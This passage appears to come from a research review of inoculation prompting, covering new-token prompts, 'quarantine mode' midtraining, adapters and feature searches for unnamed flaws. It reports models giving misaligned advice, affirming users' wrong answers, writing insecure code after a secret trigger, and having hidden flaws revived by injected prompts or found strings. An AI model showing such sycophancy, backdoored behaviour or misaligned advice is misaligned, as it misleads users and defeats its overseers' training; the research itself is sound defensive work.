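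In the restaurant experiment, the inoculated model relied more on ambiance than an ordinarily trained one when the test prompt told it to. A website that writes the prompts for its own classifier can leave out that instruction, but a diner could still put it in a review, which is also part of the prompt. The risk is greater for a public chatbot, whose users can type anything. This matters in practice because inoculation prompting is already in use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that it was used in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

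To teach the model when not to show the flaw, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the flaw, and mixes in clean examples under neutral, unrelated or negated prompts. In their first comparison, on extreme-sports advice, Africa and Holmes found that this kept more of the wanted behaviour and let less of the flaw through than the other three versions. But the method needs clean examples, which are scarce when labels are weak, and giving the model the English prompt still brought the flaw back.

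### Prompts that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes replace the English request with a new token, an extra entry in the model's vocabulary. They first train only the token, on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the flaw and one without, until the model treats it as a word for the flaw. They then use the token alone as the inoculation prompt. They delete it before releasing the model, so no typed text can produce it.

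They tested models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice and on unpopular tastes in art. In the cases where the test was informative, models trained with the English prompt and clean examples gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when given that prompt. After training with the token, the rate was at most 8%. For sports advice from Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was 32% after training with the English prompt and 0.1% after training with the token.

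The token has to acquire its meaning before it can replace a prompt. When Africa and Holmes skipped this step and gave the token the starting values of the word "thing", typing a look-alike of the token brought the flaw back. Even the trained token only hides the flaw. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could find strings that revived it.

The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment. When the system prompt didn't ask for sycophancy, Qwen3.6-27B affirmed 29.8% of users' wrong answers after ordinary training and 27.4% after training with the token. The rate was 17.7% for the English prompt with clean examples. On OLMo, the token also removed some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

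In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of a new token before any chat training. They did this by training it on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode, which the token marks. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. An ordinary inoculation prompt lowered the rate further.

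More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, 300 million tokens worked best, and increasing the amount to 1.8 billion raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. The recipe didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. Telling the main model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, so using a new token doesn't prevent the flaw from appearing when ordinary words evoke the same context.

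### Flaws that nobody has named

All of these methods need someone to identify the flaw before training, either in words or with examples, but the description can be fairly loose. Tan and colleagues trained on a mix of secure code and insecure code, with the insecure code appearing only after a secret trigger. A training prompt saying the assistant was evil when the user's message contained "an unusual token" stopped most of the damage, even though it didn't name the trigger or identify the bad examples. Prompts that mentioned evil or unusual behaviour without a trigger worked much less well.

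A prompt that correctly describes the fault in the labels doesn't help if the model refuses or is unable to act on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the untrained models refused, and only weakly elicited some other traits chosen to be hard to prompt. The paper replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays fixed during training. In Africa and Holmes's comparison on sports advice, however, the adapter also erased the behaviour they wanted to keep.

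This limits what inoculation can do for weak-to-strong training. A habit like following ambiance can be described in one sentence, but the errors of a half-billion-parameter supervisor may follow no rule anyone could write down. If the prompt is only "these labels contain mistakes", the student can't learn from it which answers to expect.

Bhalla and colleagues look for flaws before training by comparing a model's internal features on preferred and rejected answers, grouping related features, and listing the groups that differ most. For the dataset they studied, the predicted differences closely matched how the model's behaviour changed in training (R² of 0.9). They also found that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. A similar search of the restaurant labels would probably list both praise and mentions of decor, and a person would still have to decide which was the flaw.
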